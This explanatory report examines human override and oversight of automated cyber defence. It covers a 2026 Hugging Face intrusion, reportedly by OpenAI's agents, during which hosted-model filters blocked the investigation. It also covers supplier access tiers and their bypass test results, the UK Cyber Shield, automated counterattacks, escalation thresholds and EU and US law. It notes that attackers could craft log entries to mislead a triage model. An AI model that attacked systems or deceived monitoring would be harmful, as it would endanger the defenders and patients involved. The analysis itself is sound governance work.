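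The safety filters had much the same effect here as a person vetoing the work, though they are not overrides in the strict sense because no person looks at the request. The providers had set their policy in advance, knew nothing about this incident and apparently offered no quick way to appeal. The filters delayed the investigation but not the containment, which did not depend on the providers' models. If a hosted model had been choosing the containment steps, a block could have left the intruder connected.

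Hugging Face could work around the block because it had the hardware and expertise to run a large model. A hospital with two security staff probably could not set one up during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need it. Running the model there also keeps stolen credentials and attack data inside the organisation. The company says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

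Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. It described the two weaknesses after closing them, named the model it had used for the investigation, and admitted that it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data. It did not name the providers whose filters had blocked it, publish its detection rules or identify the model that triages its alerts. It also said it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a problem.

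The disclosure weakened security slightly, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and practise writing log entries that mislead it. But it also warned other defenders within days that their hosted models might be unavailable for forensic work, which probably helped them more than knowing the model's name would help an attacker.

When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI later reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably carried it out. If so, an AI developer's agents attacked a company whose responders could not get hosted models to analyse the evidence.

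### Why suppliers restrict their models

A supplier can read a request but usually can't tell whether the sender is entitled to make it. An incident responder might paste in a piece of malware and ask what it does, and so might a criminal who wants to improve it. If the supplier unlocked the model for anyone who claimed to be a responder, criminals would make the same claim. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) attributes this reasoning to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and argues that the ability to help fix a vulnerability can also help someone exploit it.

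Between April and July 2026, Anthropic's partners used its Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released so far at just over 9,300. One patch can fix several vulnerabilities, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a criminal with the same models could probably find many flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

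Suppliers have responded by checking defenders' identities in advance. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Checks and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, some smaller firms and individual researchers | Identity check; a reply within a few days |
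| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Company check and phishing-resistant sign-in; possibly a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | A limited group of organisations authorised to test them | Review by Anthropic together with the US government |

The hospital's SOC would probably qualify for Defense Access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the generally available models can still triage alerts and review code without approval. But applicants for Defense Access get a reply within a few days, which is too slow for a hospital that first applies on the Saturday night of an attack, so it has to apply beforehand.

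The hospital would also have to consider what data it sends, because a log from the records server may contain patients' names and Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic was due to introduce an option later in the autumn that would let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, Help Net Security reports, only organisations that Anthropic has approved to use certain models with zero data retention can join the programme without having their data retained.

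Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without approved access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat reports almost the same success rate, 67.6%, with no safeguards.

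These results suggest that the middle tier removes nearly all the protection against this kind of operation, so preventing misuse depends mostly on identity checks and secure accounts. A criminal who steals a Red Team login gets nearly the model's full capability. The results don't show whether Defense Access would have solved Hugging Face's problem, because the test measured how often the filters stopped attacks, not legitimate investigations. The hospital could check whether the filters would block its own investigations by submitting logs from an old incident, with patient details removed, and counting the blocked requests.

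OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In August 2026 it introduced two tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) counts 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI promises in *Daybreak* to keep "trusted access and action under human control", which could mean control by the customer's staff or by OpenAI's.

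Cost can exclude defenders as effectively as a filter can. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. According to Help Net Security, the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the company wants customers to use it within six months. OpenAI is also running a pilot with a US information-sharing centre whose members include public hospitals, though the pilot focuses on the public sector and water systems. A hospital that builds its incident response around subsidised access needs a plan for when the credit runs out.

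Governments rely on these suppliers too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to its models. A supplier that changed its filters could therefore affect a national defender as well as a hospital. The US government helps vet applicants for Anthropic's highest tier, which gives it some influence over which organisations in other countries can use the least restricted models.

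### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

The British government wants a defence that depends less on any one supplier. In April 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, argued that the country could not secure its most important systems by buying off-the-shelf products, as Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports. The following month, the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, confirmed plans for the national system now called Cyber Shield. It would cover healthcare, energy, water, transport and finance.

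On 7 July, the NCSC described a system of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks. Drawing on Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* and ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, its six functions are:

1. Reliable and explainable AI that system owners can authorise to make significant changes to live systems.
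2. Federated agents, meaning agents that different organisations run but that can identify, trust and communicate with each other.
3. Automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities, at a scale people could not manage.
4. Sharing of information between organisations, so that one can contain a threat that another has detected.
5. Automated scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses.
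6. Automated national measures, such as blocking malicious domains and networks.

The first function does not specify how much an owner would approve at a time. The hospital might give prior approval for each change, or sign one agreement that lets an agent act for a year. The NCSC could describe either as the owner's authorisation, but only prior approval would let the operator refuse to have the records server isolated that Saturday.

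The NCSC also promises that agents will work under their owners' control and authority, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. But an agent and the network it defends may have different owners. If the NCSC owned an agent that blocked traffic to the hospital, the agent would be working under its owner's authority even if the hospital objected.

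Reports of the second function differ on whose authority the agents act under. Computer Weekly describes agents that run national-level operations "on behalf of the UK" or under the authority of individual organisations. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the NCSC on agents that act on behalf of the country. ITPro and Infosecurity Magazine mention only control by individual organisations. With two possible sources of authority, the NCSC needs a rule for when they conflict. Computer Weekly adds that owners, government bodies or regulators could set the agents' limits, which makes a third source possible.

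The July announcement did not settle who could lift a national block or who would pay for a wrongful one, and several practical details were still missing in the autumn. In September, ITPro reported that the NCSC expected to publish a "problem book" on AI for cyber defence soon. *NCSC Annual Review*, a November summary by the technology trade body techUK, describes Cyber Shield as a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools. techUK was still asking how its members could take part. Its summary names the culture department as the NCSC's partner, while the July reports name the science and technology department.

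Under that division of work, the hospital could have to call any of three parties about a wrongful containment: the NCSC if the data was wrong, a supplier if the tool misread it, or its own staff if they had authorised the action. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme for agentic detection, analysis and response, so the question will arise for containment as well as patching.

Security practitioners mostly welcomed the idea but doubted that it would work as quickly as the NCSC hopes. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and that the agents could amplify existing weaknesses if they relied on poor data. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed out that many break-ins start with weak passwords and configuration mistakes, which national automation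 may not fix. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the results of large-scale scanning.

Rik Ferguson of Forescout gave the warning most relevant to the hospital. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, he supported the plan but cautioned that in medical systems a wrong defensive action "can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He asked for clear accountability for automated decisions and strong safeguards around response actions. These commentators all work for companies that sell security products or services and may benefit from a larger market for defensive tools, but that does not obviously bias them towards caution about automation.

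### A national block and a hospital that has to stay online

National blocking already exists in a simpler form. Say's *NCSC launches Share and Defend capability* explains that the NCSC uses the Share and Defend service to supply lists of malicious web addresses to internet and managed-service providers, which can then block them. The total in the headline of Security on Screen's *Almost one billion attempts to access malicious sites blocked* doesn't show how many of those attempts were blocked by mistake. Even a very small error rate would matter to a hospital if a blocked address belonged to a service it used for patient care.

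Suppose Cyber Shield is running and a criminal group starts to control its ransomware from a commercial cloud network. At 23:00 on Saturday, an agent acting for the NCSC has every internet provider block that network. The hospital's emergency department uses a medicines service on the same network to check whether drugs are safe to combine. Doctors can no longer make those checks, although the records server is healthy. The hospital's operator can't undo a block on the internet provider's equipment.

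The NCSC may still have been right to impose the block. Suppose it prevents an expected loss of 20,000 at each of 100 hospitals, costs this hospital 400,000 and costs the other 99 nothing. Blocking the network everywhere then prevents 2 million in expected losses at a cost of 400,000. Exempting this hospital would save another 380,000, because the hospital would avoid its 400,000 loss and accept an expected ransomware loss of 20,000.

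That holds only if the hospital's exemption doesn't endanger anyone else. Ransomware could spread from there to other hospitals through shared systems. If the expected damage to them exceeded 380,000, the NCSC should refuse the exemption. The hospital knows what the outage costs it, and the NCSC is better placed to estimate the danger to others, so each needs the other's information to decide well.

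Jarvis argued for central authority in *Security Minister's speech to CyberUK 2026* (2026), saying that the country can't fight "a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". If 100 hospitals each had to approve the block, the ransomware might reach several of them before the last one answered. This is a reason to impose the block without waiting, but a much weaker reason to refuse a hospital's request to lift part of it ten minutes later. Acting first and allowing local exemptions afterwards would preserve most of the speed.

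The requirements for such an exemption depend on where the block operates. If an agent changes the hospital's own firewall, the operator can reverse the change. If the provider blocks a website by refusing to look up its address, the hospital can arrange another lookup service in advance. If the provider drops all traffic to the network, the hospital needs the provider's help or a second connection that the block doesn't cover. A secret workaround would defeat the purpose of the block, so the hospital should agree any alternative route with the NCSC beforehand.

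A workable rule would let the hospital exempt one named service from the block for an hour, on a few designated workstations. The hospital would notify the NCSC at once and keep the rest of its network behind the block. This would reduce the risk of spreading ransomware without cutting off the medicines service. The hospital could register the service in advance, but the NCSC would have to keep saboteurs from seeing the register.

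The NCSC should be able to cancel the exemption if it has evidence of danger to others. If that evidence is secret, the NCSC could tell the hospital, without revealing how it knows, that the ransomware spreads through a shared connection. The hospital might then disconnect that link and keep the medicines service running. A named NCSC duty officer should make any refusal and record the reason, so that the hospital's operator isn't blamed for an outage they had no power to end.

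## Automated responses that reach outside the defended network

Even a wide national block works only on equipment inside the country that imposes it, but a state can also act on the attacker's equipment. Suppose the ransomware on the hospital's records server is controlled from a server in another country. The hospital's firewall can drop all traffic to that server, and the operator can lift the block later. A military or intelligence agency could instead break into the foreign server and disable it. Doing this by mistake can harm people who have nothing to do with the hospital, whereas a mistaken block cuts one of the hospital's own connections.

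The server may belong to an innocent party. Deeks (2020) points out in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that attackers often route their operations through other people's machines without the owners knowing. The foreign server might run the appointment system of a clinic that the intruder broke into a month earlier. Disabling it would take the clinic offline, and the hospital's operator would have no command to restore it.

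The attacker's identity is also uncertain, because the server's location shows only where the last step of the attack came from. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first that the agents behind its July 2026 break-in were probably OpenAI's. A system built to retaliate against foreign governments could easily have picked the wrong target.

Finally, the government of the country where the clinic operates might see only a hostile foreign operation and respond in kind. Deeks cites a UN research institute's warning that a state could deliberately provoke such an exchange between two of its rivals. This is provoked containment on a larger scale, involving two governments instead of one records server.

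These problems make it harder to be confident enough to act. Suppose the system estimates a 95% chance that an attack is under way, a 90% chance that this server is directing it and a 60% chance that nobody innocent depends on the server. If the three estimates are independent, the chance that all three conditions hold is about 51%. Blocking the server at the hospital's own firewall mainly requires the first two to hold.

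### MonsterMind and the confirmed programmes

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many agency documents, described a programme called MonsterMind in an interview with *Wired*. By his account, its software would look for signs of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic, block the attack and then counterattack with no person involved. He warned that attackers can fake their origin, so the response could hit the wrong country.

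Later accounts add little to Snowden's claim. Deeks writes that the NSA "reportedly developed, or at least sought to develop" a system of this kind, without using the name. Margulies (2020) writes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* that the agency was "allegedly" working on one. Neither cites official confirmation, and both rely on works that appeared after Snowden's interview, so those works may simply repeat what he said. It is unconfirmed whether the NSA finished the system or ever let it strike back without approval.

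Official sources confirm automated blocking. Deeks cites a 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, on a tool called Tutelage. Tutelage inspects three million packets (small units of network traffic) a second on an unclassified military system to prevent attacks. The board also imagined systems that would manage rapid exchanges of cyber weapons and defences. In 2017 a Pentagon unit commissioned Voltron, a project to find, patch and exploit software flaws automatically. The contract described defensive uses, although the same technology could support attacks.

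Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, accepted that the United States might need automated counterattacks but warned that one could accidentally crash an airliner. The best-known autonomous operation abroad is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet spread and updated itself without instructions, but people had chosen the target in advance, and the operation was not a response to an intrusion.

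### Margulies on speed and proportionality

Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, asks how a state can answer an attack quickly without doing excessive harm. The legal limit depends on the situation:

- Below the level of force, a state may respond to another state's unlawful act with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other state comply with the law. It must be proportionate and, where possible, temporary and reversible.
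- Against an armed attack, a state may use force in self-defence, but only as much as it needs to stop the attack.
- During an armed conflict, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Margulies argues that a state responding to a cyberattack should not have to match the original harm exactly. Nobody can control the effects of a cyber operation that precisely, so a law-abiding state would have to aim for less harm than it suffered, and the attacker would keep its advantage. He would give the victim a "margin of appreciation", meaning some leeway in judging what is proportionate.

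Margulies bases this leeway partly on a 1978 arbitration. France had stopped a US airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to halt all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that the threat was not clearly disproportionate, because such judgements can only be approximate. The leeway has limits. In one of his examples, a state damages machinery at a defence plant through a cyberattack. The victim could attack the control systems of several defence plants in return, but could not destroy the attacker's whole power grid.

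In exchange for this leeway, states would have to map a rival's networks in advance, use several automated methods that check one another, help repair unintended damage, and regularly review how their systems perform. Margulies acknowledges that some of these duties describe what the law should become.

Margulies's discussion of timing is the part most directly relevant to overrides. If a state finds malicious emails aimed at a power plant, it has time to warn staff and search the network, so immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate. But in an all-out attack on the power grid by a rival, even a few minutes' delay could leave the victim helpless. For that case, he would let the state test its passive defences beforehand and set an autonomous system to respond based on the results.

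The weakest part of this proposal is the duty to map networks in advance. In one example, a state hides malware in a rival's government networks. The malware monitors for an attack and can launch a matching one. Margulies argues that it would help the state identify the attacker correctly. But a rival that discovers the malware can't be sure what will trigger it. If both states hide such malware, one false signal could set off an exchange of attacks that neither government chose.

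It is also harder to guarantee that the effects of a response abroad can be reversed. Flooding a server with traffic usually does no lasting damage, since the service returns when the flood stops. But Margulies notes that even a temporary outage can have permanent effects, such as investors missing the chance to sell shares before the price falls. If the flooded server belongs to a clinic, a doctor may make an irreversible treatment decision while it is offline.

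### Deeks on who decides

Deeks is more concerned with who decides to use force than with how much force is lawful. If a system can respond abroad within milliseconds, nobody can consult a legislature about that response. The important decisions come earlier, when officials choose what the system may attack and programmers turn those choices into code.

Deeks expects this to weaken legislatures, which already struggle to oversee cyber operations. Congress spent months trying to see a classified presidential policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations. US law requires the military to report certain sensitive operations to the defence committees within 48 hours, but two automated systems could escalate a dispute long before then. Oversight afterwards is also difficult, because journalists have no battlefield to visit and an AI system's choices may be hard to reconstruct. Deeks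 later developed this concern into her account of the double black box.

Power could also shift within the government. Defence officials build and operate the tools, while diplomats and justice officials may not understand them well enough to object. Inside each department, programmers and operators could gain influence over lawyers. Deeks also sees a possible opposite effect. Because officials must set the system's limits before it runs, diplomats and civilian lawyers could have more time to shape those limits than they would during a crisis.

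Her remedies try to make use of that time. Legislatures would hire more technical experts and decide whether to allow highly autonomous cyber tools at all. If they did, they could specify:

- the situations and adversaries for which the tools are allowed
- the effects that the legislature will tolerate, possibly only reversible ones
- hard stops that prevent escalation
- actions that require human confirmation, such as attacking a target the system has found

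A commission of independent experts with security clearances could check compliance and publish unclassified findings. Several government departments would agree on the rules for using the tools before the military deployed them.

Deeks recognises that if a public law allowed automated responses only to attacks from named countries, an attacker could fake an origin in one of them to start a conflict. A public ban on automated action abroad would give attackers nothing comparable to exploit.

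The main objection to Deeks's argument is that scholars she cites have found little of the cyber escalation she fears so far, perhaps because states often lack a suitable tool when they want to retaliate. Deeks replies that autonomous systems could find targets faster, make intentions harder to signal and interact unpredictably with other autonomous systems. These claims are plausible but largely untested. Her argument about accountability doesn't depend on them, because a legislature can lose control of decisions about foreign attacks even if no attack starts a war.

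### Directive 3000.09 and cyber systems

The best-known US policy on human control of weapons doesn't cover these systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, contained a similar exclusion.

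Even if the directive covered cyber systems, it would not guarantee prior approval of each action. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review when they defend a staffed base against a sudden attack by engaging materiel targets, such as incoming missiles. Pentagon policy for physical weapons therefore treats some fast local defence more leniently than other autonomous attacks.

A broader rule does cover cyber systems that use AI. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive reproduces them. The one called "Governable" applies to the department's AI capabilities in general, and requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. But it doesn't require prior approval, and switching off a system can't recall a command that has already disabled a foreign server. The principle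 may not apply to a system that uses only fixed rules.

Rules about who may authorise an operation are a different kind of human control. Under a 2018 law that Deeks discusses, the president and the defense secretary can authorise action in foreign cyberspace if they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of attacks. Deeks thinks this could limit automated responses, because someone has to identify the source first. However, the two officials could authorise a series of actions at once, and a president might claim constitutional authority to act without the statute. The approval policy may contain stricter rules, but the public can't check because it is classified.

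Directive 3000.09 also leaves out other agencies. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which the first Trump administration reportedly gave more freedom to conduct covert cyber operations.

The policy may have changed since 2023. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, states that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a separate revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April, which foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.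 The doctrine concerns military targeting in general, so it doesn't establish what an automated cyber defence may do.

### The Balsillie paper's thresholds

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose more specific limits. Their paper, which Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs published in July, sets out four principles for AI systems that choose their own defensive actions:

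1. The system acts alone only within an "autonomy envelope" of permitted actions, protected assets, time limits and safe fallback modes.
2. It hands over to a person when it crosses a defined threshold.
3. It keeps records that outsiders can audit.
4. Its operators coordinate with neighbours across borders, for example by notifying them of effects on their networks.

The envelope closely resembles Ghanem's. The threshold adds a more explicit test, under which the system must escalate if

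*t* > *T* or confidence < τ*C* or risk > τ*R* or externality > τ*X*

Here *T* appears to be a time limit, "externality" is the effect on outsiders, and the τs are limits that operators and regulators would set. Once the system crosses any of them, it must request authorisation or continue with reduced authority.

The word "or" is the most valuable part of the rule because it means either condition alone is enough to require human approval. Even a system that is 99% sure a foreign server is directing the ransomware must ask a person before disabling the server if the effect on outsiders exceeds the limit. In the formula by Mohsin and colleagues, by contrast, enough trust in the system could cancel out any amount of risk.

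The rule is much less precise than it looks, because Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values for the limits and no method for measuring effects on outsiders. A defender usually can't see who depends on a foreign server. A simpler rule would work better for action abroad: the system must ask a person before running any command on a machine outside the system owner's control.

The proposal is also inconsistent about deception, such as feeding an intruder false data. It lists deception both among the actions a system might take alone and among those that should trigger escalation. An operator would have to decide which rule takes priority before using the framework.

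The paper's smart-grid scenario poses a harder problem. An attacker sends malicious commands to a substation, and the defensive system isolates part of the network within milliseconds to prevent a wider failure. The isolation is domestic but could disrupt a neighbouring country's grid. Requiring human approval for every effect on a neighbour would prevent a fast response in the kind of case that motivates the paper. The fourth principle offers a solution, since neighbouring operators could agree in advance which isolations are acceptable and how to report them.

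Such an agreement requires tiered disclosure. The neighbours would get the full list of actions the system can take on its own, and the public would see only the general rule.

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage, and they call their scenario stylised. They did not test whether a system could apply the thresholds correctly. Designers can use their principles as a checklist, but the principles are not evidence that an operator would receive the right cases in time.

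### Whether there is time for a person

Once two automated systems begin responding to each other at machine speed, a person has no time to override them. If each responds every tenth of a second, they complete 12,000 rounds in the 20 minutes that the hospital's operator needs to review one alert. The defender can avoid such an exchange by blocking the attack within its own network and leaving any action outside it to a person.

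Blocking the attack at home first also reduces the damage done while waiting for an official to decide. Suppose disabling the wrong foreign server does 2 million in harm, while the attack does 500,000 in damage before the official can decide. Under the earlier break-even rule, the system should act at once only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a block at home has already prevented nine-tenths of the damage, waiting allows only 50,000 in damage and the threshold rises to about 98%. The 51% from the earlier example is well below both thresholds.

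Disabling an attacker's server abroad may not stop the immediate harm. Ransomware that is already running can often keep encrypting files after it loses contact with the server, so isolating the infected machine is more useful. The attacker can also switch to another server. Disabling the first one may still protect other victims, but an official can weigh that benefit while the hospital's infected machines remain isolated.

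Automation could follow where an action takes place and whom it affects:

| Response | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Drop traffic to a foreign server at the hospital's firewall | The system acts, and the operator can reverse it |
| Isolate a substation on which a neighbouring country relies | The system acts within limits agreed with the neighbour and notifies it at once |
| Ask a foreign hosting company to shut down a server | A person sends the request, and the company decides |
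| Break into a foreign server and disable it | A named official approves that particular action |

Human approval can be too slow. Deeks describes how Obama administration officials argued for weeks over whether to warn other countries about plans to sabotage computer services hosted there that the Islamic State used. She cites a proposal for several departments to review response options in advance so that an official could choose one quickly during an attack. The official would still have to check the target, because a clinic might have started using the server since the review.

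Margulies's hypothetical example of an all-out attack on a power grid remains the best argument for letting a system act abroad on its own. The argument works only if blocking and isolation at home fail, a strike on the foreign system can stop the damage, and a delay of a few minutes is too long. A state relying on it would need to show that all three conditions could hold together, and that its system could recognise them while an attacker tried to deceive it.

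## What the law requires on disclosure and human intervention

Few legal duties apply when a hospital's software isolates one of the hospital's own servers. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no general law that requires a human override for automated cyber defence, or an explanation of what the defence did. They have narrower rules for certain AI systems, public agencies, serious incidents and decisions about individuals. Whether any of these rules covers the records server depends on who owns the hospital, where it is and what the defensive tool is for.

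### The EU's duties for high-risk AI

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, concern AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer, so the hospital would be a deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer, here the hospital, instructions that describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people, and ways to interpret its output. The instructions must also explain the human oversight measures and how to collect the logs. They cover much of what a system owner needs under tiered disclosure. The provider doesn't have to publish them, and it could probably write adequate ones without revealing a detection threshold.

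Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
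- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities cover refusing, stopping and reversing an action, and suspending the system. They don't clearly include forcing the system to take an action it declined. Article 14 also doesn't require prior approval for cyber defence or set a time limit for an override to take effect.

The phrase "safe state" is hard to apply to containment, because stopping the tool leaves the records server isolated. Isolation may protect the server from ransomware but endanger a patient with an allergy if staff can't see the patient's records.

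According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the deployer too has a duty under Article 26(2) to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who isn't permitted to reconnect the server would lack that authority.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

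If a provider put a given model of a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Recital 55 and the hospital's tool

A tool that only defends the hospital's records server will probably never be high-risk. Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list hospitals.

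Recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, would exclude such a tool even at a water company. It provides that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components, though a system that monitors water pressure does count. If a water company bought one product that looked for intruders and also kept the pressure within safe limits, its supplier could not rely on this exclusion, because the product would not be intended solely for cybersecurity. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation, but it does not create duties by itself.

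The exclusion makes sense for a tool that only raises alerts, but it is harder to defend for one that can take an essential service offline. A wrongful containment can endanger people much as a failed pressure monitor can.

Some defensive tools could still fall within the Act if they are part of regulated products. AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that must undergo an independent assessment. Under the Omnibus, safety components include those whose failure endangers health and safety. A tool that runs inside an infusion pump and can disconnect the pump might therefore qualify. Recital 55 concerns critical infrastructure, so it doesn't settle the question for pumps.

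Internet-connected devices are less likely to count as high-risk than they once seemed. Digital Watch's undated report *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a document in which the Commission expected AI cybersecurity components in such devices to be high-risk. The Omnibus has since excluded products that need independent assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety. That probably excludes a home router assessed only for network security or privacy.

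A supplier could also make its tool high-risk by marketing it for evaluating staff, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The supplier has a better case that a detector is not high-risk if it checks sign-ins only for security.

The locked-out radiologist might have rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the hospital relies on a contract or on her consent to justify such a decision, she can demand human intervention and contest the result. A two-hour lockout probably isn't significant enough, but one that costs her a week's paid shifts might be. Isolating a server is not a decision about a particular person, so Article 22 would not help a patient whose chart became unavailable as a result.

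### Confidentiality and national security in the AI Act

Article 78 protects the information regulators obtain. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must respect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. These limits apply to the authorities and others who apply the Act, and do not entitle a supplier to withhold from the hospital the information that Article 13 requires.

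The Act limits disclosure about critical infrastructure in two other places. High-risk systems used in critical infrastructure go on national registers instead of the EU-wide database. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation for most uses in Annex III, but not for critical infrastructure, so a water company's customers could know less about a high-risk system than a job applicant would.

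Article 2(3) goes much further and removes AI systems from the whole Act where they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if a supplier sells the same detector to an intelligence agency and a water company, only the agency's use is exempt.

This national security exemption covers Article 14 as well as Article 13, so a government with good reason to hide a detector's threshold is also exempt from the Act's requirement that someone be able to stop the detector.

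### Federal agencies in the United States

The main US rules cover federal agencies' own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, set them out in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum imposes duties on the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, but not on private hospitals.

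Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) says the inventory includes purchased products and AI embedded in other software, so a veterans' hospital that buys a defensive product containing a learned detector would need an entry for it. An entry would give an attacker little information, but the GAO audit showed how inaccurate such entries can be.

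Stricter rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety, civil rights or critical infrastructure. Isolating a veterans' hospital's records server could qualify, but isolating an office laptop probably would not. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the agency itself makes the final determination.

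Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists these requirements for high-impact systems: testing before use, a documented impact assessment, continuous monitoring and "meaningful opportunities for human intervention". OMB memorandum M-25-21 also requires a suitable fail-safe where practicable. An agency could meet these requirements with supervised automation, since the memorandum doesn't require a human to approve actions in advance.

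An agency may also waive a requirement if complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Automated containment is an obvious candidate for a waiver. The agency must publish its waivers and the reasons for them, so the public would at least know that it had waived a safeguard.

### National security systems after June 2026

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or the direct conduct of military and intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. The definition does not cover an unclassified Pentagon payroll system.

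The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an October memorandum also known as NSM-25, governed AI in these systems until 5 June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum also rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25. That ended the duty to list high-impact national security AI, so there are now no lists from which to publish the summaries Patel proposed.

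NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue a replacement policy with reporting requirements. The policy should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The deadline passed on 3 September, and the two bodies don't appear to have published one. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public.

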